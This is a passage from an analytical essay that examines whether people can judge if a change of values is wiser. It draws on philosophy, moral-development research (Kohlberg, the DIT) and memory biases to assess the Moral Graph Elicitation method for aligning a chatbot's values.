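In another of Harman's examples, someone who is lazy and likes to challenge authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. They can predict that the army will make them tough and respectful, and that they will then value these traits. Harman thinks this prediction gives them no reason to join. The mother in the homework case is in a similar position. If she builds on her son's interests and he grows up to design computer games, she will be glad of it, because she will love the young man he has become. But she would also love him if she had enforced homework hours and he had become a conscientious accountant.

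Harman's argument does not make later views worthless. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees with Derek Parfit that the reasons we will have in future sometimes carry authority now. And Taylor can say that he never relied on gladness. Pete's change is a gain because he gave up a belief he couldn't defend, and it would be a gain even if he missed the old arrangement. When people judge whether a new value is wiser, then, the narrator's contentment at the end of a story is almost no evidence that it is.

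L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and the bite changes what a person cares about. Harman assumes the earlier self can foresee the later self's attitudes and asks whether those attitudes should count. For Paul, the earlier self can't properly imagine the new life, and the later self judges it by preferences that life created. This undermines Mill's idea of a competent judge, because the experience that qualifies people to judge a life may also have changed their values in its favor.

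But some experiences can teach people something only by changing them. Someone who takes up the violin starts to hear things they used to miss, and it would be odd to call that a bias. Other people can check the violinist's new ability, for example by testing whether they can tell when a note is flat. There is no such test for a change in what someone enjoys or admires, so the vampire's enthusiasm could reflect either learning or bias.

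People can also change their values because they can't have what they wanted. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. A girl whose family takes her out of school may, as a woman, sincerely say that she has no use for education and has found peace in looking after others. Her case is awkward for a definition that calls a value wiser if it leaves a person no longer needing the old one, because giving up hope has the same effect. Klingefjord and colleagues can answer that her new value is wiser only if she stopped needing education because she better understood what she had wanted from it. That is a good answer, but it requires a judge to know how the change came about, including which options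 the person had, and a story of a few sentences can easily leave that out.

### Conversion in both directions

Religion is a hard test for all these arguments because some people gain faith, others lose it, and both call the change growth. C. S. Lewis was an atheist from his teens and became a Christian in his early thirties. In *Surprised by Joy* (1955), he credits a friend with curing him of "chronological snobbery", the assumption that an idea is discredited because it has gone out of date. Charles Darwin, who had once planned to become a clergyman, lost his Christian faith. His autobiography describes how he came to think the Old Testament no more trustworthy than the sacred books of the Hindus. He wrote that his disbelief grew slowly and that he had never since doubted his conclusion.

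Darwin and Lewis each describe the removal of an error, as Taylor's argument requires, but believers and unbelievers can each explain the other side's example in their own terms. Darwin regretted losing his taste for poetry and music, and a believer may say that he lost his faith along with it. An unbeliever may say that Lewis had longed for something since childhood and found a story to satisfy that longing. Darwin himself considered whether he had become a worse judge, like a man who has gone colour-blind and whose failure to see red is no evidence against it. He replied that the comparison would work only if people everywhere shared the same inner conviction of God, and that they don't.

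Taylor's argument can still help if it is applied to smaller steps. Lewis was right to drop the idea that old beliefs are false because they are old, but he could have done so and remained an atheist. Darwin could have concluded that the Old Testament is unreliable history and remained a Christian, as many people do. Each man corrected a mistake, but the correction accounts for only part of his change in belief. A participant who has to say whether someone became wiser "after moving from A to B" gives a single answer for both the correction and the belief the person ended up with.

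Mill's rule does worse, because its verdict depends on which way people happen to be moving. Lewis and Darwin had each been both a believer and an unbeliever, so both qualify as competent judges, and the majority of people like them would have to decide. Suppose that in one generation 90 people leave the church and 10 join it, and that all of them are happy where they ended up. The competent judges then favour unbelief by nine to one. If a revival reverses the numbers in the next generation, the verdict reverses too, although nothing about God or the good life has changed.

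Perhaps Lewis and Darwin would have agreed if they had both known everything and had unlimited time to think. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith doubts that we can count on this. He considers the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. That version would have to learn an enormous amount, and the order in which it read books or met friends might affect the values it ended up with. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel could call its effect brainwashing or a better view of life. After reading it, the altruist will call it a better view of life, but this doesn't show which description is right.

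Carlsmith grants that different ways of reflecting may lead people to many of the same values. Few people, however they reflected, would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. That gives some hope that people would come to agree about cruelty or addiction, but less that they would agree about discipline versus curiosity, or about the religious values that some participants brought to the question about abortion. One participant felt that her faith had matured since college, but someone who had left her church over the same years could also have felt that their doubts had matured.

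### What would make a wisdom judgment right?

In the invented homework case, 62 of 100 people said the move from discipline to curiosity was wise. They might be right in at least three senses, and we would need different evidence to support each one.

On one reading, people who judge curiosity to be wiser are right if it really is the better value in that context, whatever anyone thinks. To support the claim that they are right in this sense, researchers would have to show that judges respond to whatever makes a value better. Taylor's argument suggests an indirect check, which is needed because researchers can't compare the verdicts with a list of moral truths. Good judges should approve of changes that correct an identifiable mistake and withhold approval when the story told about a change is pleasant but includes no correction. They should also notice when an equally good story could be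 told about the reverse change. Agreement among people who start from opposed positions would also support the claim, provided that they didn't all learn the same prejudice from the same culture.

Alternatively, the 62 people might be predicting that a person who made this change would endorse it on reflection. This seems closest to what Klingefjord and colleagues mean, and Edelman and colleagues also want to judge an improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the value. It is also easier to investigate, because real people can reflect and report back. But their approval has to meet a stricter test than that of someone who has just read Carlsmith's novel. Carlsmith describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause and would reject her passion if she learned that it came from a wish to impress a friend. A researcher would therefore need to know whether people still endorse a change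 after learning what caused it and hearing the best case for their old value. If the answer depended on the order in which they heard these things, the 62 would have no single fact to predict. An invented narrator can't reflect, so the prediction has to be about real people in similar situations, and someone has to specify which people those are.

The procedural reading requires less. A wisdom judgment is then like a vote, which can be foolish but not inaccurate, and what matters is the fairness of the procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues list legitimacy among their aims. On this reading, the participants' view that the graph was fair is direct evidence of success, though it is almost no evidence about moral truth or what people would endorse on reflection.

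In one sense, a procedure can be fair without reliable judges. Elections are legitimate although voters are often wrong, and drawing lots is fair although it involves no judgment. A developer who wanted only fairness could likewise accept unreliable judgments about wisdom, but would still have to make sure that the answers belonged to the participants. If the same people would have voted the other way after a slightly different story, whoever wrote the story had more influence on the result than the voters did. If their answers changed from week to week for no reason, the procedure would be a lottery that nobody had agreed to.

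A purely procedural defence also loses the original reason for asking about wisdom, which was to gain the insight of people who had learned something. A fair procedure doesn't supply insight that its participants lack. Chang makes a related point about individuals. She sets aside theories on which a value-neutral procedure for cleaning up a person's desires could determine what that person ought to do, and sides with critics who reply that such a procedure yields an "ought" only if it makes a substantive assumption. A vote among 500 people is a different sort of procedure, but the same objection applies if someone calls its winner wise. The developer could truthfully say that people accepted the result and thought the process fair, but it could say the same of an ordinary vote, which would be cheaper to run and easier to explain.

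## Do people recognise more developed moral reasoning?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have shown people several arguments about a moral problem and asked which is better, more convincing or wiser. Participants in MGE do something similar. But the psychologists, unlike Klingefjord and colleagues, already had a theory of which arguments were more developed, so they could compare people's answers with it.

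### Kohlberg's stages

The theory comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people about invented dilemmas. In the most famous one, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, he cannot afford the drug that might save her, and he has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg ignored the decision and scored the reasons, which he sorted into six stages. People can argue for or against stealing at any stage. These illustrations all favour it:

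1. Heinz will get into trouble if he lets his wife die.
2. He needs her, and she would do the same for him.
3. A good husband looks after his wife, and people will think badly of him if he doesn't.
4. Marriage brings duties, and society would fall apart if people ignored them.
5. Property laws exist to serve people, and a community that thought about it would put a life first.
6. Heinz could accept stealing here whether he turned out to be the husband, the wife or the chemist.

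At Kohlberg's conventional stages (3 and 4), people take the expectations of their group or society as given. At his postconventional stages (5 and 6), they judge those expectations against a further ideal.

Kohlberg thought the later stages of moral reasoning were also better. Someone at Stage 3 relies on the approval of the people around them. They move on when they notice that everyone else relies on the approval of different people, and see that strangers need common rules. Like the changes Taylor describes, this one removes a fault in the old view. If Kohlberg was right, people should be able to see what is wrong with reasoning they no longer use.

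### Sorting reasons from simplistic to wise

Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, tested whether people recognise more developed moral reasoning, using 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils. Participants received three sets of nine short statements based on Kohlberg's scoring manual and sorted each set from "simplistic" to "wise". Each set had one statement for each of Stages 1 to 5 and one for each step in between. The researchers did not ask which statement was most moral, because the word suggests old-fashioned rules to Dutch students.

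All nine statements in a set supported the same action. In one set, for example, every statement gave a reason why Heinz should not steal. Participants were told to disregard whether they agreed with the action. The statements were of similar length, and sentence complexity had no significant relation to stage. Participants therefore couldn't reproduce Kohlberg's order just by favouring an action they liked or more complex sentences.

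Boom and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each person's order and Kohlberg's. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Sample | People | Average age | Average correlation | Best-fitting correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian pupils, grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Russian pupils, grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
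| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.59 means, very roughly, that a student put seven in ten pairs of statements in Kohlberg's order, compared with five in ten by guessing. The youngest pupils put about six in ten pairs in that order.

For the last column, a program changed the spacing of the nine statements, and their order if necessary, to maximise the average correlation for each sample. This would have revealed any other idea of wisdom that participants shared, but no alternative order described the answers better than Kohlberg's. The correlation for the youngest pupils rose from 0.34 to 0.58, largely because the program could treat the higher-stage statements as nearly equal.

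People had trouble ranking those statements. As a group, the university students clearly separated the full stages up to Stage 4, but not Stage 4 from Stage 5. The Russian pupils separated the stages only up to about Stage 3. They put the remaining statements in more or less random order, so these had similar average ranks.

The limit also depended on people's own development. Boom and colleagues gave most participants a separate multiple-choice test of moral reasoning and split them into three groups by score. The average correlation with Kohlberg's order was 0.33 in the lowest group, 0.48 in the middle one and 0.62 in the highest. Each group drew clear distinctions only up to roughly its own stage. Across everyone who took the test, scores correlated at 0.51 with success at the sorting task. This gives some support to Mill's idea that people can compare only what they have experienced.

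Individual rankings were erratic, and only 2 of the 749 participants gave the same ranking in all three sets. The group results were much steadier, and the two Dutch samples produced almost the same pattern, so averaging removed a lot of noise. But the participants had not made distinctions at the top, and averaging could not add them.

Even at the group level, participants ranked one type of statement, reasoning between Stages 4 and 5, lower than the theory predicts. Kohlberg had once described this step as a "relativistic" phase on the way to something better. Boom and colleagues don't explain the low ranking. Participants may have failed to recognise this reasoning as more developed, or Kohlberg may have placed it too high in the sequence. Asking more students would not settle which.

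The same doubt applies to the rest of the order. A match with Kohlberg's theory shows that ordinary people agree with a theorist, and both could be wrong. The match is still some evidence that the order is right, because Kohlberg did not build his theory from rankings like these.

### Preferring arguments one cannot restate

Some earlier studies suggest that people favour better reasoning before they fully understand it. Nisan and Koriat (1989) report in *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* that Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg (1969) found people rated higher-stage arguments as better and more convincing than lower-stage ones. According to Boom and colleagues, people in this research usually preferred arguments from above their own stage and rejected those from below it, but could accurately paraphrase arguments from at most one stage above their own. Someone at Stage 2 might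 therefore prefer a Stage 5 argument without being able to paraphrase it accurately.

Walker, de Vries and Bichard (1984) considered whether people were just responding to complicated language. They had participants compare pairs of statements from five stages, and still found the preference for higher stages after controlling for the difficulty of the wording.

This seems to conflict with the sorting study, in which people did badly with reasoning above their own stage. The two results are compatible if people judge all arguments above their own stage to be superior but cannot rank them against each other. Boom and Molenaar proposed a similar model in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, in which people distinguish the stages below their own but treat the higher ones much alike.

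People may prefer an argument they can't restate because they have tacit knowledge. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) point out in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that people can often pick their old telephone number from a list when they couldn't have recalled it, and that experts frequently can't explain how they solve a problem. If moral judgment is similar, it makes sense to show people a story and ask for a verdict, as MGE does, without requiring them to defend it. But people may instead be responding to tone. Words like "dignity" and "society" sound impressive whether or not the reader follows the argument, and controlling for difficult language only partly deals with this, because simple sentences can also sound noble.

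Nisan and Koriat examined how the quality of people's arguments relates to what they choose. They asked 49 Israeli pupils aged 16 and 17 to say what was right in ten dilemmas. Four weeks later, the pupils reread eight of the dilemmas with the decision already made and wrote the best justification they could. In half of these, the decision matched the pupil's own choice. Two judges who did not know the pupils' choices scored the justifications by stage of moral reasoning, with 100 points to a stage. Justifications averaged 336 points when the decision matched the pupil's choice and 313 when it did not, a difference of about a quarter of a stage.

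Nisan and Koriat think people compare the arguments for each side and choose the side with the more developed ones. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that pupils tried harder when defending their own choice. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for MGE. If people choose by the quality of the arguments, their verdict on a story is some evidence about the case for the new value. If they find better arguments for what they already favour, they will probably read a story more charitably when they like how it ends.

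Another finding is more favourable to MGE. In each of the eight dilemmas, pupils wrote better justifications for one decision than for the other, whether or not they agreed with it. In five dilemmas, among pupils who had rejected that decision, those asked to defend it wrote better justifications than those asked to defend their own choice. The better-defended decision was the less popular one in three dilemmas, and on average only 55% of pupils had chosen it. De Vries and Walker had earlier found that even supporters of the death penalty gave more developed arguments against it than for it. People can evidently sometimes argue better for a position they reject, so asking about the quality of reasoning could produce a different result from holding a vote.

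### Development or politics?

James Rest turned Kohlberg's interview into a multiple-choice test, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974. After each dilemma, participants read 12 questions that someone might consider, such as whether a community's laws will be upheld. They rate the importance of each question and rank the top four. The main score reflects how many postconventional questions they place in the top four and how highly they rank them.

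To catch people who choose by tone, Rest included some questions that sound lofty but mean nothing. An invented example is whether the totality of life exceeds its own particularity. Researchers discard the answers of anyone who ranks too many of these questions highly or answers too inconsistently. In Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001), *DIT scores and political ideology*, 28 of 126 students failed one of these two checks. In Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), *DIT2*, 46 of the 200 people who took the original test failed its checks.

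We can't tell from these figures how many people were swayed by the tone, because some will have answered carelessly, and Rest and colleagues suspected that the original checks were too strict. But the problem was common enough for the test's designers to plan for it. The MGE trial had no similar check, such as decoy cards, although GPT-4 wrote all the cards in the same fluent style.

Meaningless questions cannot detect people who understand the options and choose by political sympathy. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) argued that most people do this, writing that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing" (quoted in Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*). Emler and colleagues had people take the DIT as themselves and again as someone with different politics would. Right-wing participants scored higher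 when they answered as a left-wing radical would. Since they could pick out postconventional reasoning on request, they seem to have understood it and disagreed with it.

An older experiment appears to show the opposite. When McGeorge (1975) asked people to fake a good score on the DIT, they couldn't, although they could easily fake a bad one. Bean and colleagues take this as a sign that people cannot identify reasoning above their own level. But it may only show that people were already giving the answers they thought best. A conservative who is asked to look as moral as possible will presumably still give conservative answers.

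Fisher and Sweeney, whose work Bean and colleagues describe, found the same political shift as Emler in 112 American accounting students. Their later experiment, with 221 students, is the most relevant to MGE because they changed only the instructions. Among students given the usual instructions, liberals scored well above moderates and conservatives. Other students had to identify the statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Conservatives in this second group scored higher than those given the usual instructions, liberals scored somewhat lower, and the political gap disappeared.

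So people with different politics may agree more about which reasoning is most developed than about which considerations matter most to them. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on something like this when they ask participants which values are wiser rather than which they prefer. But the students may have been guessing what the test's designers wanted, and MGE participants could do the same, since it is fairly obvious which value a transition story is meant to present as wiser.

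Bean and colleagues repeated the role-play with 98 students and found no significant shift in either direction. They also question Fisher and Sweeney's earlier data, in which the average Stage 6 score was about twice that of Rest's reference sample. But with only 98 students divided among several conditions, they could easily have missed a real effect.

*Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test* (Han, 2023) checked individual questions in a short version of the DIT for bias, using answers from more than 1,400 students at a university in the southern United States. Among people with the same overall level of reasoning, no question meaningfully favoured one political group, religious group or gender. A few slanted questions are therefore unlikely to bias the test. All the questions could still share a slant, which this method can't detect because it calculates the overall level from those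 same questions.

Rest's group accepts that people with higher scores tend to be more liberal. Narvaez and colleagues put the correlations mostly between 0.40 and 0.60. Rest and colleagues compare the relationship to that between height and weight, which are related but distinct. They report that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores across samples ranging from schoolchildren to people with doctorates. Scores also correlate at above 0.6 with measures of how well people comprehend moral arguments. Political taste alone would hardly explain these results. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, also found that the order of the stages in the answers fitted Kohlberg's order well.

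Narvaez and colleagues tested the claim more directly with 96 members of a liberal and a conservative church in Minnesota. They used DIT scores, political identity and religious belief to predict opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech. Together the three gave a correlation of 0.79 and predicted opinions better than any one of them alone. But participants described their politics on a single five-point scale, and the opinions were mostly about civil liberties, so the DIT could have improved the prediction by picking up political views that the scale missed.

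The evidence on comprehension suggests that Emler and colleagues probably went too far in equating the two. But they seem right that a low score can mean disagreement rather than a lack of understanding. This would matter most at the boundary between Stages 4 and 5, where Boom and colleagues also say they cannot completely rule out a political explanation.

### Whose idea of maturity?

Kohlberg claimed that people in all cultures go through the stages in the same order. Snarey (1985) reviewed studies from 27 countries and found good support for the lower stages but little postconventional reasoning, particularly in traditional village communities. Gibbs and colleagues (2007) reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries and again found a common progression, from concern with punishment and personal advantage to concern with relationships and society. Those studies used a questionnaire that covers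 only Stages 1 to 4, so they cannot show whether the postconventional stages are universal too.

Rest and colleagues blame the interview for the rarity of postconventional reasoning, because people get credit in it only for what they can put into words. Postconventional answers are indeed more common on the DIT. Critics argue instead that the highest stages describe one school of Western philosophy. Kohlberg based Stage 6 on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that fair rules are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Many thoughtful philosophers reject Rawls's theory, and that seems a poor reason to call their moral reasoning immature.

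Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, largely concede this. They recall the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience on an American commission that set rules for research on human subjects. Its 11 members could agree about particular cases, but not about the principles that justified their decisions. Rest and colleagues therefore replace Stages 5 and 6 with a broader category, postconventional reasoning, which appeals to ideals that other people can share and examine, and that do not favour some people at others' expense. They call their definition "less daring, more tepid" than Kohlberg's. It covers conservative and libertarian philosophers as well as Rawls, and it leaves open how far cultures resemble each other, which they treat as a question for research.

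The new definition is fairer but still not neutral, because it excludes religious views on which God's will is not open to human scrutiny. The woman in the MGE trial who looked to the Bible for guidance would count as less developed if she held such a view. She could reasonably reply that whether scripture needs to pass human scrutiny is exactly what believers and unbelievers disagree about. If even specialists cannot define the highest stages neutrally, ordinary participants who disagree about those stages are not necessarily bad judges.

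### From stages to values cards

This evidence applies to MGE only by analogy, because stages of reasoning are not values. A stage is a way of justifying a choice, whereas a values card lists what someone attends to when choosing. Discipline is not a lower stage than curiosity, because people can justify either one at different stages. One parent might want a child to have either because the neighbours would approve, and another because a child has a right to develop his talents.

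Boom and colleagues also used a different task. They kept the recommended action the same and varied the reasons for it, while in MGE the value itself changes, so participants' own preferences are more likely to affect their judgments. People also don't move from one value to the next in a standard order. Most adults once reasoned like a Stage 2 child and can look back on it, but someone who judges the move from discipline to curiosity may never have relied on either.

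If the analogy holds, MGE participants should be good at rejecting crude values. Suppose that under one card the chatbot would attend to whether the boy is frightened enough to obey, and under another to whether he understands why homework matters. Most people would probably agree on which was wiser, as they did about Stage 1. They would find it much harder to choose between two values that thoughtful people could defend, such as curiosity and a healthy family environment.

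MGE mostly produces the harder comparisons. The interviews are designed to get past crude answers, so few crude values are likely to reach the vote. Which values win also depends heavily on the edges between the best ones, because PageRank passes support from each value to those judged wiser. The graph could therefore be right about which values to reject even if its choice among the best were close to arbitrary. In one study, 275 Dutch students each sorted three full sets of statements, and as a group they still could not separate Stage 4 from Stage 5. The average edge in the MGE trial rested on far less data, with at most 15 votes.

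## Can people tell whether they themselves have become wiser?

In the studies of moral reasoning, people judged arguments that others had written. The mother who says she became wiser after giving up homework hours has a harder task because she must compare her present values with ones she can only remember.

Klingefjord and colleagues expect that replacing MGE's generated stories with real ones from users' conversations would make the graph more legitimate and robust. They don't specify how a program would find such stories or who would judge them. But if researchers made this change, reports like hers would become important to MGE, because people usually describe a change in their values by looking back, with words like "I used to think".

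### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once we know what happened, how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending.

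People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

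Hindsight bias could lead the mother to think that strictness was always bound to fail, and so to exaggerate how much she has learned. But it also affects strangers, as it did Fischhoff's participants, who had no part in the war. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) similarly found that people thought better of a doctor's decision to operate if the patient survived, although the doctor had the same information either way. Readers of a transition story also know how it ends, so they may give curiosity credit for the narrator's happy hours of reading about astronomy, when another person might have lost interest within a week. Knowing the outcome could therefore have affected the 2023 trial, even though nobody in it had to report on their own growth.

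### Rebuilding the earlier self

Another problem with first-person reports is how people remember their former selves. The psychologist Michael Ross argued that people reconstruct these by starting from what they are like now and asking how they are likely to have changed. They assume that traits they consider stable were always the same, and if they think something has changed them, they adjust their picture of the past to fit. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* calls the belief that we can retrieve our old attitudes unaltered the "direct-access fallacy".

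In one of Ross's experiments, some students heard that frequent toothbrushing is harmful, and others heard that it is beneficial. The first group then remembered brushing less often over the previous two weeks than the second group did. The message had changed the first group's opinion of brushing, and they remembered habits that matched it.

People can even fail to notice that they have changed their minds. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing children to integrate schools. The students then joined a discussion in which a well-prepared participant working for the researchers argued the other side. Many changed their views and then recalled their original opinions as close to their new ones. People like these would have no transition story, so a collection of first-person stories would leave them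 out.

Conway and Ross found the opposite error in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). They recruited students who wanted to improve their study skills, had them rate those skills, and randomly assigned them to a course or a waiting list. The course did not improve grades. Afterwards, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. Students who took the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list made no systematic error. Six months later, the course participants also remembered their grades as better than they were.

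Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because the students on the waiting list had just as long to forget. The course participants expected to have improved, but their skills had hardly changed, so they could see an improvement only by remembering their earlier skills as worse than they were. Many accounts of growing wiser also involve an experience that people expect to improve them, such as a year of therapy, a religious conversion or the birth of a child. When a culture teaches that such experiences make people wiser, its members are likely to share this bias.

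People may also believe they have become wiser because the belief is flattering. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, propose that people keep a good opinion of themselves by criticising their distant past selves and complimenting their recent ones. In two studies, participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current selves. In a third, participants believed they had improved, even though their self-ratings from the time showed no improvement. The theory predicts that this tendency is stronger for qualities people consider important, which for most people presumably include wisdom.

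The effect doesn't always appear. *Change Over Time*, a study from Gustavus Adolphus College, asked participants to look back three and a half months and found no such criticism of themselves, people close to them or acquaintances. Three and a half months is a short time for a person to change much, but Wilson and Ross had found the effect over about two months.

People might also belittle their past selves without any wish to look good. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, start from the assumption that good qualities are more common than bad ones, but less varied. The qualities people share with their former selves are therefore more likely to be good, and the qualities that differ are more likely to be bad. If this is right, people asked how their values have changed will tend to describe the old ones unflatteringly, because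 the question directs their attention to differences.

### Growth after a trauma

Psychologists have compared reported and measured growth most closely in people who have been through a trauma. On the usual questionnaire, the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, people rate how much they have changed because of a crisis, for example in their appreciation of life or closeness to others. To answer each item, they have to estimate how they are now and how they were before, then judge how much of the difference the crisis caused.

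*Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (Frazier, Tennen and colleagues, 2009) compared how much students thought they had grown after a traumatic event with how much their answers about their current state had changed. The researchers surveyed undergraduates twice, two months apart, about their current state in the areas the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory covers. Between the two surveys, 122 of the students experienced a traumatic event.

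Reported growth was generally unrelated to growth on the before-and-after measure. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed since the first survey, whereas those who had grown more on the before-and-after measure had become less distressed. Reported growth was also associated with coping by looking for something positive in what had happened. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, a study of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, describes earlier research as often finding a small relationship between perceived and actual change, not none.

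This comparison is limited because two months may be too short for much growth, and the before-and-after measure also relied on students' self-reports. Subtracting one imprecise rating from another gives an even less precise result, which would weaken the relationship even if people judged their own growth accurately. But imprecision doesn't explain why reported and measured growth were related to distress in opposite directions. That difference suggests the questionnaire partly measured an effort to cope.

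Asking people again doesn't show whether their first answers were accurate. In *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, Park and Sinnott (2018) followed 83 survivors and found that their scores on the growth inventory were stable over a year. The scores are therefore fairly reliable, but a person who consistently exaggerates their growth would also give stable answers.

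Coping can't be the whole explanation either. *What makes a thriver?* points out that people also report growth after happy events, when there is no distress to relieve. A general belief that one improves with time would explain reports of growth after both happy and traumatic events. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* notes that people who already see themselves as improving can easily credit the improvement to the trauma.

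Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues (2022) studied wisdom more directly in *None the Wiser*. Every three months for a year, 499 people described the most significant recent event in their lives and how they had thought about it, including whether they recognised the limits of their knowledge and considered other people's perspectives. This let the researchers track changes in the answers without asking anyone whether they had become wiser. They found no general growth in wisdom after adversity. Among people with health or money troubles, wisdom stayed about the same in those who reflected on events from a distance and declined in those who immersed themselves in the experience. These answers are also self-reports, but people can describe how they thought about a recent argument without a theory of how they have changed.

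### Remembering one's own wrongs

The evidence so far mostly concerns skills and personality, but Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2017) asked about morality in *I'm Not the Person I Used to Be*. In one study, 48 people aged 20 to 30 recalled as many occasions as they could from the past ten years when they had lied to someone or been lied to. In another, 44 people did the same for emotional harm. Both groups rated how wrong each act was on a seven-point scale.

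People judged their own older acts more harshly than their recent ones. On average, they rated a lie from about ten years ago around one point worse than a lie from the past year, and for emotional harm the difference was about 1.4 points. Their ratings of wrongs that others had done to them showed no such trend. This counts against the simple explanation that people forget minor wrongs and remember serious ones, because such forgetting should have affected both kinds of memory.

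A third study, with 100 people online, looked at whether people felt they had changed instead of how much time had passed. Participants recalled one wrong from a period when they felt like a very different person and another from a period when they felt much the same as now. Leaving out ties, 72% judged their own lie from the "different" period to be worse, and 75% said the same about emotional harm they had caused. Again, judgments of what other people had done did not differ significantly between the two periods.

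Stanley and colleagues think this helps people see themselves as morally improving. But they had no ratings from the time, so they can't show that anyone was wrong. A 25-year-old looking back ten years may really have told crueller lies at 15. What people did may also be the reason they say they were very different back then. The study shows that people perceive moral improvement in themselves, but not how much of it is imaginary.

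### When people see decline instead

People think some things have got worse, including other people's morality. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar result. In a new study for the paper, 698 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for people in 2010 and 4.39 for people in 2020.

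If morality had been declining for decades, people should have described current behaviour more negatively as the years passed. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with about 4.5 million respondents in total. The answers hardly changed. Many of the questions were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, so falling standards are less likely to have hidden a decline than if the questions had only asked whether people were "respectful".

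Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present looks worse than the past because people hear a lot of bad news about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. This explanation predicts a different result for friends and relatives, about whom people hear more good things. The 283 participants in one study thought that individuals in general had become slightly less moral between 2005 and 2020, by 0.15 points, but that people they knew personally had improved by 0.23 points.

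The participants rated kindness and honesty, not wisdom, but the direction of their error seems to depend on whom they are judging. If so, researchers would not be able to correct self-reports of moral progress by subtracting the same amount from everyone's. Someone who reads a stranger's real story may be less ready to see improvement than the person who wrote it.

### When a report of growth deserves belief

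People sometimes notice when they have changed. In *Do People Know How Their Personality Has Changed?*, Robins, Noftle and colleagues (2005) followed students through four years of college and found that the students' views of how they had changed partly matched the differences between their earlier and later personality tests. So people's reports of how they have changed have some value despite memory errors, although they are a poor measure of how large a change was.

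Other people sometimes confirm reported growth. In a study of women with breast cancer, Weiss (2002) found that husbands largely supported their wives' reports of growth. The husbands' agreement is better evidence than the wives' reports alone, but a husband has probably heard his wife's account many times and may share her belief that serious illness makes people wiser. A colleague who noticed the change without hearing her account would be a more independent witness.

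A person's later judgment of their former self may be the correct one. Before a course on leadership, a manager may think she listens well because she doesn't know what good listening involves. Afterwards she sees that she used to interrupt people constantly, so her new, lower rating of her former self is more accurate than her original one. For this reason, researchers who evaluate training sometimes ask people at the end of a course to rate themselves as they were at the start.

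The reply is especially plausible for wisdom, because recognising one's own ignorance is part of becoming wise. It doesn't explain the study-skills experiment, where students were asked to recall the ratings they had actually given and got them wrong. But it means that a gap between an old rating and a new view of the past isn't always an error. To tell whether it is, researchers would need evidence of how the person used to behave, such as a recording of one of the manager's old meetings.

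How researchers ask also matters. In *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*, Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) compared several ways of collecting these backward-looking ratings and got the least biased estimates of a programme's effect when people rated their present and former selves in separate surveys. Presumably it is harder to make the ratings show an expected improvement when they aren't side by side.

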